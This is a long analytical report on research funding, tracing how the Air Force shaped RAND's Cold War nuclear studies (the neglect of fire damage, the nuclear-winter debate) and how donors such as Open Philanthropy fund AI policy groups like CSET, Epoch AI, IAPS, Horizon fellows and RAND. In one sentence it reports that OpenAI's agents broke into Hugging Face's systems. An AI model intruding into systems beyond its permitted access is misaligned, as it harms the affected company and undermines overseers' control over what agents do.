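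Collins's *Cold War Laboratory* focuses more on RAND's origins as a project meant to connect military and aircraft industry leaders. At first, an advisory council of aircraft company executives governed it. People with that background could argue for years about where bombers should go without doubting that the country needed many of them. RAND's later independence was real, but it developed among people who agreed with the Air Force on the most important points.

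Hounshell similarly argues that RAND researchers' belief that the Soviet Union could easily destroy the United States affected which problems they chose and how they approached them. Many thought they were helping to save the human race. American Heritage describes them as cut off from the rest of the world and full of confidence in the "RAND way" of thinking about the bomb.

In 1951 Nathan Leites, a RAND political scientist, published *The Operational Code of the Politburo*, which tried to work out the rules of Soviet conduct from the writings of Lenin and Stalin. One rule was that the Communist Party must always try to gain control of a country, however backward. Everyone from RAND's 1950s research staff whom Hounshell came across in four years of research praised the book. Hardly anyone at RAND would have thought of proposing a study arguing that Soviet leaders were more cautious than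 the book claimed, so the Air Force had no need to suppress one.

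## What Air Force-funded nuclear research left out

A sponsor and its researchers can also overlook the same physical effects. Fires destroyed much of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, yet for the next half-century American war planners counted blast damage but not fire damage. Until 1982, almost no scientist had asked how smoke from thousands of such fires would affect the climate. Both omissions count against the favorable view of Cold War research, though RAND was only one part of the system that produced them.

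### Why planners counted blast and not fire

Leaving out fire affected how many weapons planners thought they needed. Suppose a plan required destroying 80% of a city's factories, and the blast from one warhead would flatten 50%. A planner who counted only blast would add a second warhead, even if fires from the first would have burned most of the rest. Eden (2004) argued in *City on Fire* that this method let planners demand a far larger arsenal than necessary.

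Lynn Eden, a researcher at Stanford University, doesn't think that was a motive for leaving out fire damage. In *Whole World on Fire*, she traces the omission to the Air Force's doctrine of precision bombing. An air force that wants to hit particular buildings needs to know how to knock them down. Harold Brode, a physicist who spent decades studying blast, writes in *Book Review on Fire* (2005) that civil engineers who understood how structures respond to shocks helped develop the early targeting methods, but no comparable experts on fire did. He adds that the survey teams in Hiroshima and Nagasaki had instructions to measure blast damage, and that some were annoyed because the fires made this harder.

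The military kept investing in what its experts already did well. Blast predictions became very good, while fire seemed too unpredictable to use. *Measuring the Unthinkable* (Nolan, 2004) describes how Brode later led a team under government contracts that built a model of fire damage. Officials kept asking for more work on the model, and in 1992 the Pentagon decided not to change its war plan. Eden quotes Vice Admiral Michael Colley as saying that "fire is gravy", since the planned attack was already devastating.

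In *Response to My Critics*, Eden (2006) reports finding little sign that officials avoided the subject of fire because it horrified them or because they feared the public's reaction. Officers weren't especially sensitive about fire and didn't expect their calculations to become public. She describes a briefing on the nuclear war plan at which someone asked how many people the plan would kill. The briefer replied that the subject was "counter-military operations" and carried on.

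Counting fire damage would have made the Air Force's weapons look more powerful, but it would also have made buying more of them harder to justify. It is therefore hard to infer the planners' motives from their choice.

The physicist Peter Zimmerman thought Eden was alleging a conspiracy, which she firmly denied in *Book Review on Fire* (Eden 2005). Their explanations differ less than this exchange suggests. In his review of *Whole World on Fire*, Zimmerman (2005) blames ordinary government inertia and points out that nobody had a reliable way to calculate mass fires until the 1980s. Brode thought the planners could have included fire as early as 1948, but other fire researchers disputed his methods, and Eden accepts that Brode could be wrong.

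If fires really are unpredictable, it was reasonable to leave them out when making sure that a target would be destroyed, but doing so was a bad way to estimate what a nuclear war would do to everyone else.

### The missing smoke

Weapons scientists considered some global catastrophes. During the Manhattan Project, Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. But the scientists overlooked smoke, partly because of how they tested weapons. *An Overview of Climatic Aspects of Nuclear Winter* (Jones and Malone, 1985) explains that the explosions before 1963 were so far apart in time and place that nobody appreciated what hundreds or thousands of fires might do together. Most of the tests also took place over deserts, coral atolls and other places with little to burn.

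The question of what smoke from a nuclear war would do came from outside the American military. In 1980 the Swedish environmental journal *Ambio* commissioned a series of studies on nuclear war. In one, published in 1982, the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated that smoke from burning forests and cities could block much of the sunlight for weeks. GAO's *Nuclear Winter* (1986) describes two earlier American assessments, from 1975 and 1979, that focused on other effects, such as fallout and ozone damage.

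Turco, Toon and Ackerman, with James Pollack and the astronomer Carl Sagan, then calculated how far temperatures might fall. Smoke high in the atmosphere absorbs sunlight but lets much of the ground's heat escape, so the surface cools. In their paper, published in *Science* in December 1983, they called the result "nuclear winter". They estimated that 100 megatons, the explosive force of 100 million tons of TNT, might be enough to cause freezing temperatures in summer.

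Their model was crude. It included changes with altitude but not from place to place, treated the planet as all land or all ocean, and had no seasons. The authors acknowledged many of these limits, but Sagan published the warning in *Parade*, a magazine with more than 10 million readers, before the paper came out.

### Who paid for the warning

Pollack, Toon and Ackerman worked at NASA's Ames Research Center. Richard Turco worked for a private company, R&D Associates, and Sagan was a professor at Cornell. Their jobs suggest that taxpayers supported much of the work, but don't show which agency, if any, paid for the calculations.

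Government employment did make publication harder. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, drawing on a biography of Sagan, recounts that the Ames director, Clarence Syvertson, feared antagonizing the Reagan administration. Pollack called Sagan, a more famous ally than most researchers have, and Sagan persuaded Syvertson to drop his objections.

Foundations seem to have helped with the publicity. Almost 100 scientists discussed the findings at a meeting in Massachusetts in April 1983, and a conference in Washington presented them to the public on October 31 and November 1. According to *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), Robert Scrivner of the Rockefeller Family Fund brought together foundations and scientific groups that favored disarmament, and about two dozen foundations joined the effort. This account is hostile and gives no amounts, so grant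 records would be much better evidence of what each foundation paid for. If the account is right, donors helped publicize a danger that NASA managers were nervous about discussing.

The evidence about the Pentagon's money is firmer. GAO reports that the Defense Department requested and funded a National Academy of Sciences study in early 1983, months before the *Science* paper appeared. In December 1984 the Academy called nuclear winter plausible but said it couldn't quantify it with confidence. The government spent about $3.5 million on the subject in fiscal 1985, mainly through the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation. The budget for 1986 was $5.5 million, which some scientists thought was too little.

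The government's own weapons scientists took the idea seriously. In August 1983, researchers at Lawrence Livermore, one of the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories, found that a large war could reduce sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere by 90% or more. Their report was unclassified, but the department didn't release it to the public for decades, according to Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024). Teller, who had founded the laboratory, looked for ways to refute or weaken the theory but conceded he couldn't rule it out. The National Security Archive (2022) found that a Defense Nuclear Agency briefing in February 1984 used the phrase "atmospheric trauma".

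Military money therefore did pay for research on nuclear winter, but mostly after Crutzen and Birks had raised the subject.

### Accepting the science but not the policy

Sagan (1983) argued in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* that the nuclear powers should cut their arsenals until no war could cause a nuclear winter. He put the threshold between 500 and 2,000 warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union together had almost 50,000, so the Pentagon would have had to give up most of its nuclear weapons.

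Congress ordered the Defense Department to assess nuclear winter. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) quotes the 1985 reply, in which the department said that the possible effects only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war. According to the publisher's summary of Badash's *A Nuclear Winter's Tale*, the department defended the arms buildup already under way by claiming that it would prevent a war and therefore a nuclear winter. The White House science office objected to GAO's discussion of policy implications because it thought this gave the theory too much credibility.

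The Pentagon had some good arguments. The science was uncertain, and deep cuts to nuclear arsenals might have made a crisis more dangerous by tempting one side to strike first. Soviet leaders also might not have believed the nuclear winter theory, in which case it wouldn't have deterred them.

Some work for the government was more open to change. A 1985 report to the Pentagon considered what nuclear winter might mean for strategy, targeting and civil defense, though it was not official policy, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. RAND also published a paper, *Nuclear winter*, on the implications for American and Soviet strategy. Its summary warns that politics might get in the way of "sober consideration" of the subject. Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that the prospect of nuclear winter changed American or Soviet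 nuclear policy.

### How the estimates changed

Better models made some predictions more severe and others milder. Jones and Malone, who worked at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, described simulations in which sunlight heated the smoke and lifted it above the rain that would have washed it out, so the smoke lasted longer. But the oceans kept the coasts warmer, and after 40 days, half to three-quarters of the sunlight was getting through over much of the Northern Hemisphere. The 1983 paper had estimated that light might fall to a few percent of normal.

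The table compares some of the main estimates. All but the Livermore figures come from Scouras and colleagues.

| Study | War | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Turco and colleagues, 1983 | US–Soviet, 5,000 megatons | Land at about −20°C after a month |
| Lawrence Livermore, 1983 | US–Soviet, 5,300 megatons | Continental land up to 30°C colder |
| Improved models, early 1990s | Large US–Soviet war | Land 10°C to 20°C colder on average |
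| Regional war study, 2007 | India–Pakistan, just over 1 megaton | World 1.25°C colder on average, for years |
| Later Los Alamos study | India–Pakistan | Modest changes for a few years, no nuclear winter |

Critics of the later Los Alamos study argued that it had modeled the wrong kind of fire for a crowded city. The two sides disagreed mainly about how much fuel would burn and whether a firestorm would form. Military planners had neglected similar questions since the 1940s, so the old gap in fire research may still make the climate estimates less certain.

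The funders' interests only partly predict the results. Open Philanthropy, which funds work on catastrophic risks, gave a grant for research on how nuclear war would affect food, oceans and the economy, and two of the scientists it supported were among the critics. Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory, found little effect. But Livermore repeated the exercise and found a larger effect than Los Alamos had, though it didn't last as long as some earlier studies had predicted.

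The Pentagon's focus on immediate damage outlasted the Cold War. The Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* describes the Pentagon's existing assessments as limited to "prompt military effects", such as blast and local fallout.

### What carries over to AI

AI research could easily develop similar habits. An agency that starts by testing whether a model gives accurate answers will hire people who are good at such tests, and it will probably keep paying them to improve the tests. Weapons scientists missed the smoke partly because they set off their bombs separately. Researchers who test one AI agent at a time could similarly miss what happens when thousands of agents in different agencies and companies fail in the same week.

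A sponsor's reaction also depends on what it would have to give up. Fred Iklé's locks made nuclear weapons safer and let the Air Force keep all of them, while Sagan's threshold would have eliminated most of the arsenal. The Air Force officer's study of AI agents could lead to either kind of advice. If she recommended a better shutdown procedure, her superiors might be grateful. If she concluded that no procedure would work and the unit shouldn't use the agents, they might accept her experiments but insist on deploying the agents more carefully instead.

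They might be right, since giving up a useful defense also has risks. But a center that depends on their funding would have trouble studying that choice impartially.

The comparison with AI is much weaker on who controls the technology. The Air Force owned the bombers, held the data about them and could move them when RAND recommended it. Private companies control most of these things for AI, so a federally funded research and development center with full access to Air Force files could learn how a unit used a model, but not necessarily how the company had trained it. The Air Force could refuse to buy the model, but the company could still sell it to other customers.

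Pentagon-funded researchers may find some criticism of an AI model easier because the Pentagon didn't build it. A report that the model is dangerous embarrasses the supplier first. But the Pentagon has more to lose if it has already planned its operations around the model.

Outsiders can also study AI more easily than they could study nuclear war. GAO noted that nuclear winter researchers had to guess at likely targets because the war plans were highly classified, and nobody could test the effects of a nuclear war by experiment. A think tank can test a released AI model itself, but it needs the company's permission to test an unreleased one, which neither a federal contract nor a foundation grant can guarantee.

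Early RAND had few competitors, but universities, companies and many think tanks now study AI policy. A danger that one center overlooks is less likely to go unnoticed for 37 years, as the danger from smoke did after Hiroshima. But officials can also more easily replace an adviser whose advice they dislike. If a few donors fund most of the think tanks, there may be fewer independent opinions than organizations.

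The nuclear precedent is good evidence that a military sponsor will sometimes fund research showing that its own equipment could cause a catastrophe, especially if it can fix the problem and keep the equipment. But the precedent gives little reason to expect that a center working for that sponsor would be the first to notice a new kind of catastrophe.

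## How donors shape AI think tanks

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the biggest funders of nonprofit work on AI safety. They give mainly through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose staff recommend which grants the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, should make. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes that include AI safety, global health and animal welfare. Coefficient Giving has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which uses of money do the most good. Many effective altruists think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

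### Who pays three research organizations

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple who fund Good Ventures and are the main funders of Open Philanthropy, paid to start Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Good Ventures' grant record, *Georgetown University*, lists $55 million over five years to launch the center. Open Philanthropy added $42 million in 2021, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). CSET announced that this brought its funding for 2019 to 2025 to more than $100 million, so nearly all the money at that point came from the couple.

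Other foundations gave much less. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists $2 million in 2019 for the center's work on AI and cybersecurity. The foundation gave that program another $3 million in 2022 and made a $275,000 grant to the whole center in 2024.

CSET's *Funding Policy* groups the center's donors by how much they gave. Only Open Philanthropy gave more than $10 million, and six others gave between $1 million and $10 million. If these ranges cover all gifts since 2019, the smaller donors gave between $12 million and $66 million in total, and Open Philanthropy's share is roughly 60% to 90%. Its share is probably closer to 90%, because a share near 60% would require each of the six to have given almost $10 million.

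Open Philanthropy's share of CSET's funding may be falling. CSET's annual report for 2025 doesn't list Open Philanthropy among that year's donors (CSET, 2026). Only Google.org (Google's charity) and Craig Falls, an individual donor, gave $1 million or more. The report doesn't explain Open Philanthropy's absence, but it may be because the 2021 agreement already provided money through 2025.

Some of the center's newer money comes from the industry it studies. Apple and Nvidia donated in 2025, and its full donor list also includes Microsoft, Scale AI and the foundation of Elon Musk, who owns an AI company. A think tank that adds donors like these depends less on Open Philanthropy, but it also has a new reason to avoid publishing work that might offend them.

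Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI progress, depends even more heavily on one donor. It doesn't make policy recommendations, but governments use its research. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every gift of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving supplied $47.8 million of the $50.1 million in gifts with listed amounts, or about 96%, which is only slightly less than the share of FFRDC funding that comes from the federal government. Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch's total income is somewhat lower, because Epoch also earns money from contracts with governments and companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

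The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is stricter about company money. Under its *Governance* policy, it accepts funding from philanthropies and individuals but not from for-profit organizations. The policy page doesn't name the donors, but some have published their grants. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2024) records $828,049 for salaries and other running costs, following an earlier grant that January. Longterm Wiki's *General support of The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* lists $572,000 in 2025 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, including a $300,000 matching pledge. Outsiders can't calculate either donor's share of the institute's income without knowing the total.

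| Organization | Largest known donor | Known gifts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Open Philanthropy | $97 million (2019 and 2021) | Roughly 60% to 90% of gifts |
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | $47.8 million (2022 to 2026) | About 96% of listed gifts |
| IAPS | Open Philanthropy | At least $0.8 million (2024) | Unknown |

### Influence without editing

Donors can affect what officials read about AI by deciding which organizations exist, even if they never read or change a draft. Open Philanthropy funded CSET, which by its own account was the first think tank in Washington devoted entirely to security and emerging technology. Within about three years of opening, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports.

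Donors' calls for applications also influence which questions researchers study. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which had a January 2026 deadline, asked for projects that would help reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. A political scientist who thinks those risks are small and wants to check the main arguments for them could reasonably say that her study would keep donors from wasting money, but an applicant who already accepts the danger has a much easier case to make. A cancer charity's preference for applicants who think cancer is worth studying is uncontroversial, but experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so it matters whether the political scientist can find another funder.

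Renewal gives the donor another chance to influence an organization. CSET's first grant lasted five years, as long as the longest sponsoring agreement an FFRDC can have. Dewey Murdick, the center's director at the time, said this kind of funding let researchers pursue important topics "without being wedded to short-term project deliverables". But the same announcement described the larger grant as a vote of confidence in the center's "policy outcomes" as well as its work, which suggests that the donor also cared about the center's effect on policy in Washington.

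Epoch's funding has been less certain. Coefficient Giving gave it general support every year from 2022 to 2026, usually in separate gifts of $2 million to $9 million. In October 2026 it gave $22.7 million, almost half of its total support for Epoch to that point. A foundation can decline to renew a grant without giving a reason, whereas a federal sponsor must at least assess an FFRDC's objectivity before renewing its agreement.

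Restricted grants seem to matter less at Epoch, where they made up only $3.4 million of Coefficient Giving's total. Most of that paid for a public tracker of data centers. Restricted grants can also be fairly broad. Hewlett's 2019 grant for CSET's cybersecurity program covered attack, defense and the risk of accidents, which left the researchers plenty of choice in what to study. But a restricted grant can have a lasting effect if the center hires specialists for the work and then looks for more money to keep them.

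CSET says its agenda comes from policymakers' questions and from its own staff. It also requires employees to disclose outside interests, which it records in a register and reviews regularly. These rules would help if a researcher owned shares in a company they were studying, but they don't address CSET's dependence on its largest donor. The conflict rules for FFRDCs similarly don't address dependence on the sponsor.

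### People in common

Grantmakers, researchers and AI companies also have personal and professional ties. Jason Matheny was CSET's first director, then worked in the Biden White House and became head of RAND, which has also received Open Philanthropy grants. In 2023 he joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to help the AI company Anthropic keep to its public mission. The same year, according to Politico, Luke Muehlhauser, a senior AI governance official at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

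The trust has since recruited from other think tanks. Richard Fontaine, chief executive of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), joined in June 2025 (Longterm Wiki, 2026). Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had also joined. He had already announced plans to leave Carnegie.

These positions need not involve money. A RAND spokesman called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee", and an Open Philanthropy spokesman said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. The connections could also be useful, because someone who helps oversee an AI company learns things about it that an outsider can't. But a CNAS researcher who wanted to write that Anthropic's safety promises were worthless would know that their boss, Fontaine, helps oversee the company. Even if Fontaine would welcome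 the report, the researcher might decide to write about something else.

### The Horizon fellowships

Donors can also pay the salaries of people who work for lawmakers. A 1970 law lets nonprofits cover these salaries. In 2022 Open Philanthropy effectively created the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows.

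By October 2023, Horizon was paying more than a dozen AI fellows. Each of the three senators working on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had a Horizon fellow for AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing companies that build advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments, and at CSET and RAND.

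Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, the watchdog group that revealed Dennis Blair's shares, called this a conflict of interest. He said congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman and former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought using Horizon as an intermediary hid where the money came from. He compared it to a pro-Israel lobby funding foreign policy experts for congressional offices through a supposedly separate foundation.

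Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program had no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for their views on long-term AI risk, and did not send fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had taken no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows. Both organizations pointed out that other groups, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also fund fellows in Congress.

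The denials about screening are only partly convincing. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the program would consider people who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks". It also said the program valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview, so the document fell short of a test of belief. Zwetsloot also would not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

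Several of the offices said, correctly, that senators or permanent staff made the decisions. But an office takes a fellow because it lacks someone who understands AI, and that lack also makes the fellow's advice harder to check. Two fellows attended a Senate forum on AI that was closed to the public, which shows they had access. Showing that a fellow changed a bill to suit a donor would be much harder, because a fellow who already agreed with the donor wouldn't need instructions.

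Zwetsloot said he hoped Congress would eventually employ enough experts to make such fellowships unnecessary. Until then, Skaggs's request for full disclosure seems reasonable and easy to meet. Offices could still get help, and a lobbyist or voter who read a bill could find out who paid the people who worked on it.

### The couple's Anthropic shares

Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. The company went public on November 19, 2026. That day, a New York Times article, much of which appears in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026), reported that the couple's original stake was worth billions of dollars. The couple had transferred it to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally. Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit.

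Transferring the Anthropic shares to a nonprofit removes most of the couple's personal conflict of interest but may leave an organizational one. If the nonprofit funds AI policy research, the amount it can give depends partly on Anthropic's share price. For example, if it held $5 billion of shares, and the price fell 10% because a think tank persuaded Congress to delay Anthropic's next model, the nonprofit would lose $500 million, about five times what CSET had raised for its first several years. The think tank's managers could see this conflict without any pressure from the nonprofit.

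The nonprofit could solve this by selling the shares and buying something else. But if AI advances very quickly, the shares should rise in value just as the need for safety research grows. Epoch, which invests some of its own money in AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, explains that gains would give it more to spend when its work matters most. A foundation could make the same argument for keeping Anthropic shares, but readers would trust its grantees' work on Anthropic less.

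### Alarm and silence

Critics accuse these donors of creating too much alarm about AI and too little criticism of AI companies.

Critics were already accusing donors of alarmism about AI in 2023. That year Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had worked on the White House's AI policy, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". He thought Congress would pay attention to AI only once, and that funders were using up its attention on the wrong problem. Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, worried that lawmakers would neglect existing harms such as bias and the loss of privacy. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, September 2026) made a similar complaint about groups that warn of AI's dangers. The Trump White House has also attacked effective altruism, according to *How AI giants will reshape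 global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026).

Donors have clearly brought more attention to warnings about AI, but that doesn't show whether the warnings are true. Foundations seem to have helped publicize nuclear winter in 1983, and scientists still had to work out how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. If donors only fund researchers who were already worried, the public hears more from worried researchers, but those researchers are still writing what they believe.

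In a post on X, Bass (2026) argued that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, could not judge Anthropic fairly because its funders depend on Anthropic's stock. He said the same money pays for frightening news coverage that makes the models seem powerful and builds support for rules that would protect Anthropic from competitors. He called for a congressional investigation.

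Bass goes too far when he describes METR as being on Anthropic's "payroll". By his own account, the money comes from a foundation that holds Anthropic shares, not from the company. He identifies the foundation as Good Ventures and puts its stake at more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million in early 2025. The couple have not confirmed either figure or that the shares went to Good Ventures.

Even if he is right about the shares, his claim that the funders would collapse without Anthropic looks doubtful. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* shows assets of $7.94 billion and expenses of $377 million for 2024. A $500 million stake would have been about 6% of the assets, and the rest could have covered expenses at the 2024 level for almost twenty years. His later figure of $7.7 billion is more troubling, because a stake that size would be about half of the foundation's total assets if its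 other assets hadn't changed. Anthropic's collapse would then hurt the foundation's grantees badly, though most of them could probably survive it.

His theory is also hard to test because it can explain almost anything a grantee does. Warning about AI counts as advertising Anthropic's product, and staying quiet counts as protecting Anthropic's shares. A narrower claim would be easier to check, such as that researchers with this funding treat Anthropic's safety failures more gently than similar failures at OpenAI or Google. Someone could test that by comparing reports on similar incidents, without having to guess at anyone's motives.

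A stronger argument is that the rules would protect big companies. In 2023 critics said that only rich companies could afford to comply with a licensing system. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, replied that the rules would apply only to the most advanced models, and so would burden OpenAI and Anthropic but not startups. Both could be right. A startup too small to need a license would have an advantage at first, but might then find it harder to grow into a serious competitor. However, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing at the time because it "looks like picking winners", which is evidence against the view that the whole campaign was for Anthropic's benefit.

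Levine also called the idea that money motivated the funder or its grantees "misguided", and said that many grantees working on AI policy didn't particularly share the funder's concern about catastrophe. CSET said it had complete discretion over its projects and recommendations. Its recent work partly supports this, since much of it is about China's military, computer chips and the workforce, which would be unlikely priorities for a center paid to raise alarm about rogue AI.

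### Disagreeing with a funder

Moskovitz himself has criticized Anthropic, saying in his statement to the Times on the day of the listing that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down". An investor mainly trying to protect the share price would have chosen another day to say so. But the statement is a weak test of whether grantees can oppose Anthropic, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already said something similar. In September, Huo (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both wanted a slowdown, so a grantee who repeats that view is agreeing with the company's public position.

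Licensing is a better example, because some grantees and Anthropic's co-founder were on opposite sides. In 2020, Open Philanthropy made a grant specifically for the work of Paul Scharre, a researcher at CNAS, who later argued for licensing advanced AI. Matheny also recommended licensing to Congress. Neither position seems to have damaged relations with Anthropic, since Matheny became one of its trustees in 2023 and Scharre's boss became one in 2025. However, the disagreement was fairly polite, and Open Philanthropy's own spokesman was willing to defend licensing.

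Grantees have also investigated AI companies. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in two outside organizations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). The case shows that this money can pay for close scrutiny of a leading company. It is weak evidence of how grantees would treat Anthropic, because bad news about OpenAI could raise the value of Anthropic's shares.

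A harder test would be a think tank that accused Anthropic of endangering the public, said its donor's shares in the company were part of the problem, and then asked to renew its grant. Grant databases are of limited help in studying such cases because they list the grants funders made, not the ones they refused. Coefficient Giving could help by publishing, with the organizations' consent, a list of the renewals it declined and its reasons. Some grantees might prefer to keep a refusal private, since other donors could read it as a sign of bad work.

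### Money from the stock listings

Anthropic's listing is about to create many more donors. The company was worth a record $1.5 trillion when it began trading. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which Pollard values at $112 billion at the offering price. Many of its 5,300 employees will become millionaires, though many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The company matches gifts of shares from employees, about half of whom take part.

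Anthropic also plans its own fund, to which it committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by 50% above a set baseline. Olson valued the initial commitment at $100 billion, assuming a $2 trillion valuation, but it would be worth about $75 billion at the actual offering price.

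Estimates of the total are similar, perhaps because they use similar assumptions. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe calculated in May that the leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects roughly $40 billion. His projection depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public, and OpenAI said in September that it would delay its listing. Share prices could also fall before the donors sell, and people who promise to give away fortunes often take decades to do it.

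Most of the money will presumably go to other causes, such as global health. But if 1% of $37 billion went to AI policy, that would be $370 million a year, about as much as Good Ventures spent on everything in 2024. Think tanks that now depend on one foundation could have dozens of donors to choose from. Berger has said he doesn't expect Coefficient Giving to be overwhelmingly dominant. Effective altruists have also become wary of relying on one funder since the failure of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had been a major source of their money.

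Having more donors would make it safer for a think tank to annoy any one of them, but the donors might still agree with each other. Anthropic's founders and employees have worked at the same company, own shares in it, and may have similar ideas about what AI will do. A think tank with fifty such donors might easily replace one who disliked its report on chip exports, but find it very hard to replace all fifty after a report arguing that the government should take control of Anthropic.

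Anthropic's fund raises a more direct problem, because the company would own it outright. Anthropic says none of the fund's shares will pay for lobbying or political giving, but policy research normally counts as neither, so the fund could still support a think tank that studies AI regulation. The company hasn't announced any plan to do so. The use it discusses most is helping workers who lose out because of AI.

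IAPS's ban on money from for-profit organizations seems to rule out a grant from this fund. The ban would not automatically rule out a gift from one of Anthropic's founders, since the institute accepts individual donors, or from a foundation that held billions of dollars of Anthropic shares. The institute also refuses money that it believes might compromise its independence, so its managers could turn these gifts down, but they would have to make that judgment themselves. Readers could check that judgment more easily if the institute named its donors and asked the large ones how much of their wealth is in AI companies.

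## RAND's AI work and its two sources of money

RAND runs four federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) and an AI center that relies on donors to fund much of its research. Jason Matheny, RAND's president since 2022, is responsible for all five. RAND is therefore a good test of whether gifts make a government adviser more independent or just give it a second funder to please.

### Mostly federal money

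RAND reported revenue of $469.7 million for fiscal 2025 in *How We're Funded*, with about 71% coming from federal agencies. The four FFRDCs' federal spending that year equaled about half of RAND's revenue. Contributions came to $59.2 million, or 13%, and foundations supplied another $32.2 million. Companies, including Microsoft's Dutch business, paid $2.9 million.

Donors have quickly become more important to RAND. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* record $96.7 million of contributions in fiscal 2025, up from $32.7 million the year before. RAND's website gives a lower figure of $59.2 million, probably because accountants count a multi-year pledge in the year the donor makes it. Donors restricted about three-quarters of the $96.7 million to particular purposes or periods. A single donor accounted for about 68%, or roughly $35 million, of the money promised but not yet paid. The accounts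 don't name this donor, who may have no interest in AI.

### Gifts for the president to spend

In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion. RAND had received four more gifts on the same terms by May 2025. The table draws on the funders' records, including Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

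| Date | Amount | How Matheny allocated it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | A technology policy training program and a research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The same two uses, RAND's graduate school and a new center for research on China |
| July 2024 | $2.5 million | The training program and the research fund |
| August 2024 | $6 million | The Technology and Security Policy Center |
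| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 |

These gifts add up to $27 million, but the total may be much higher. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026) lists another $10 million from Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, in September 2025. The grants database Grantable lists two more Good Ventures grants to RAND from 2023, for $10 million and $666,667. It describes them only as "general support", as it does the April and October gifts, so they may or may not have been for AI. In total, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's philanthropy has given RAND between $27 million and $48 million since 2023.

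Other donors are also interested in AI. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center* lists about $1 million from Jaan Tallinn in 2025.

RAND's list of donors for fiscal 2025 includes the National Philanthropic Trust, with a note that Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, recommended the gift. Neither "Open Philanthropy" nor "Good Ventures" appears on the list. RAND has disclosed the connection, but a reader has to know the funder's new name to notice it.

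Matheny could spend the money at his discretion, which gave him much more freedom than an ordinary project grant would have. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* describes an earlier grant of $103,000 to complete a report on legalizing marijuana. RAND had asked for that money and owed the donor the report. Matheny could in principle have spent the later gifts on a different subject, such as water shortages.

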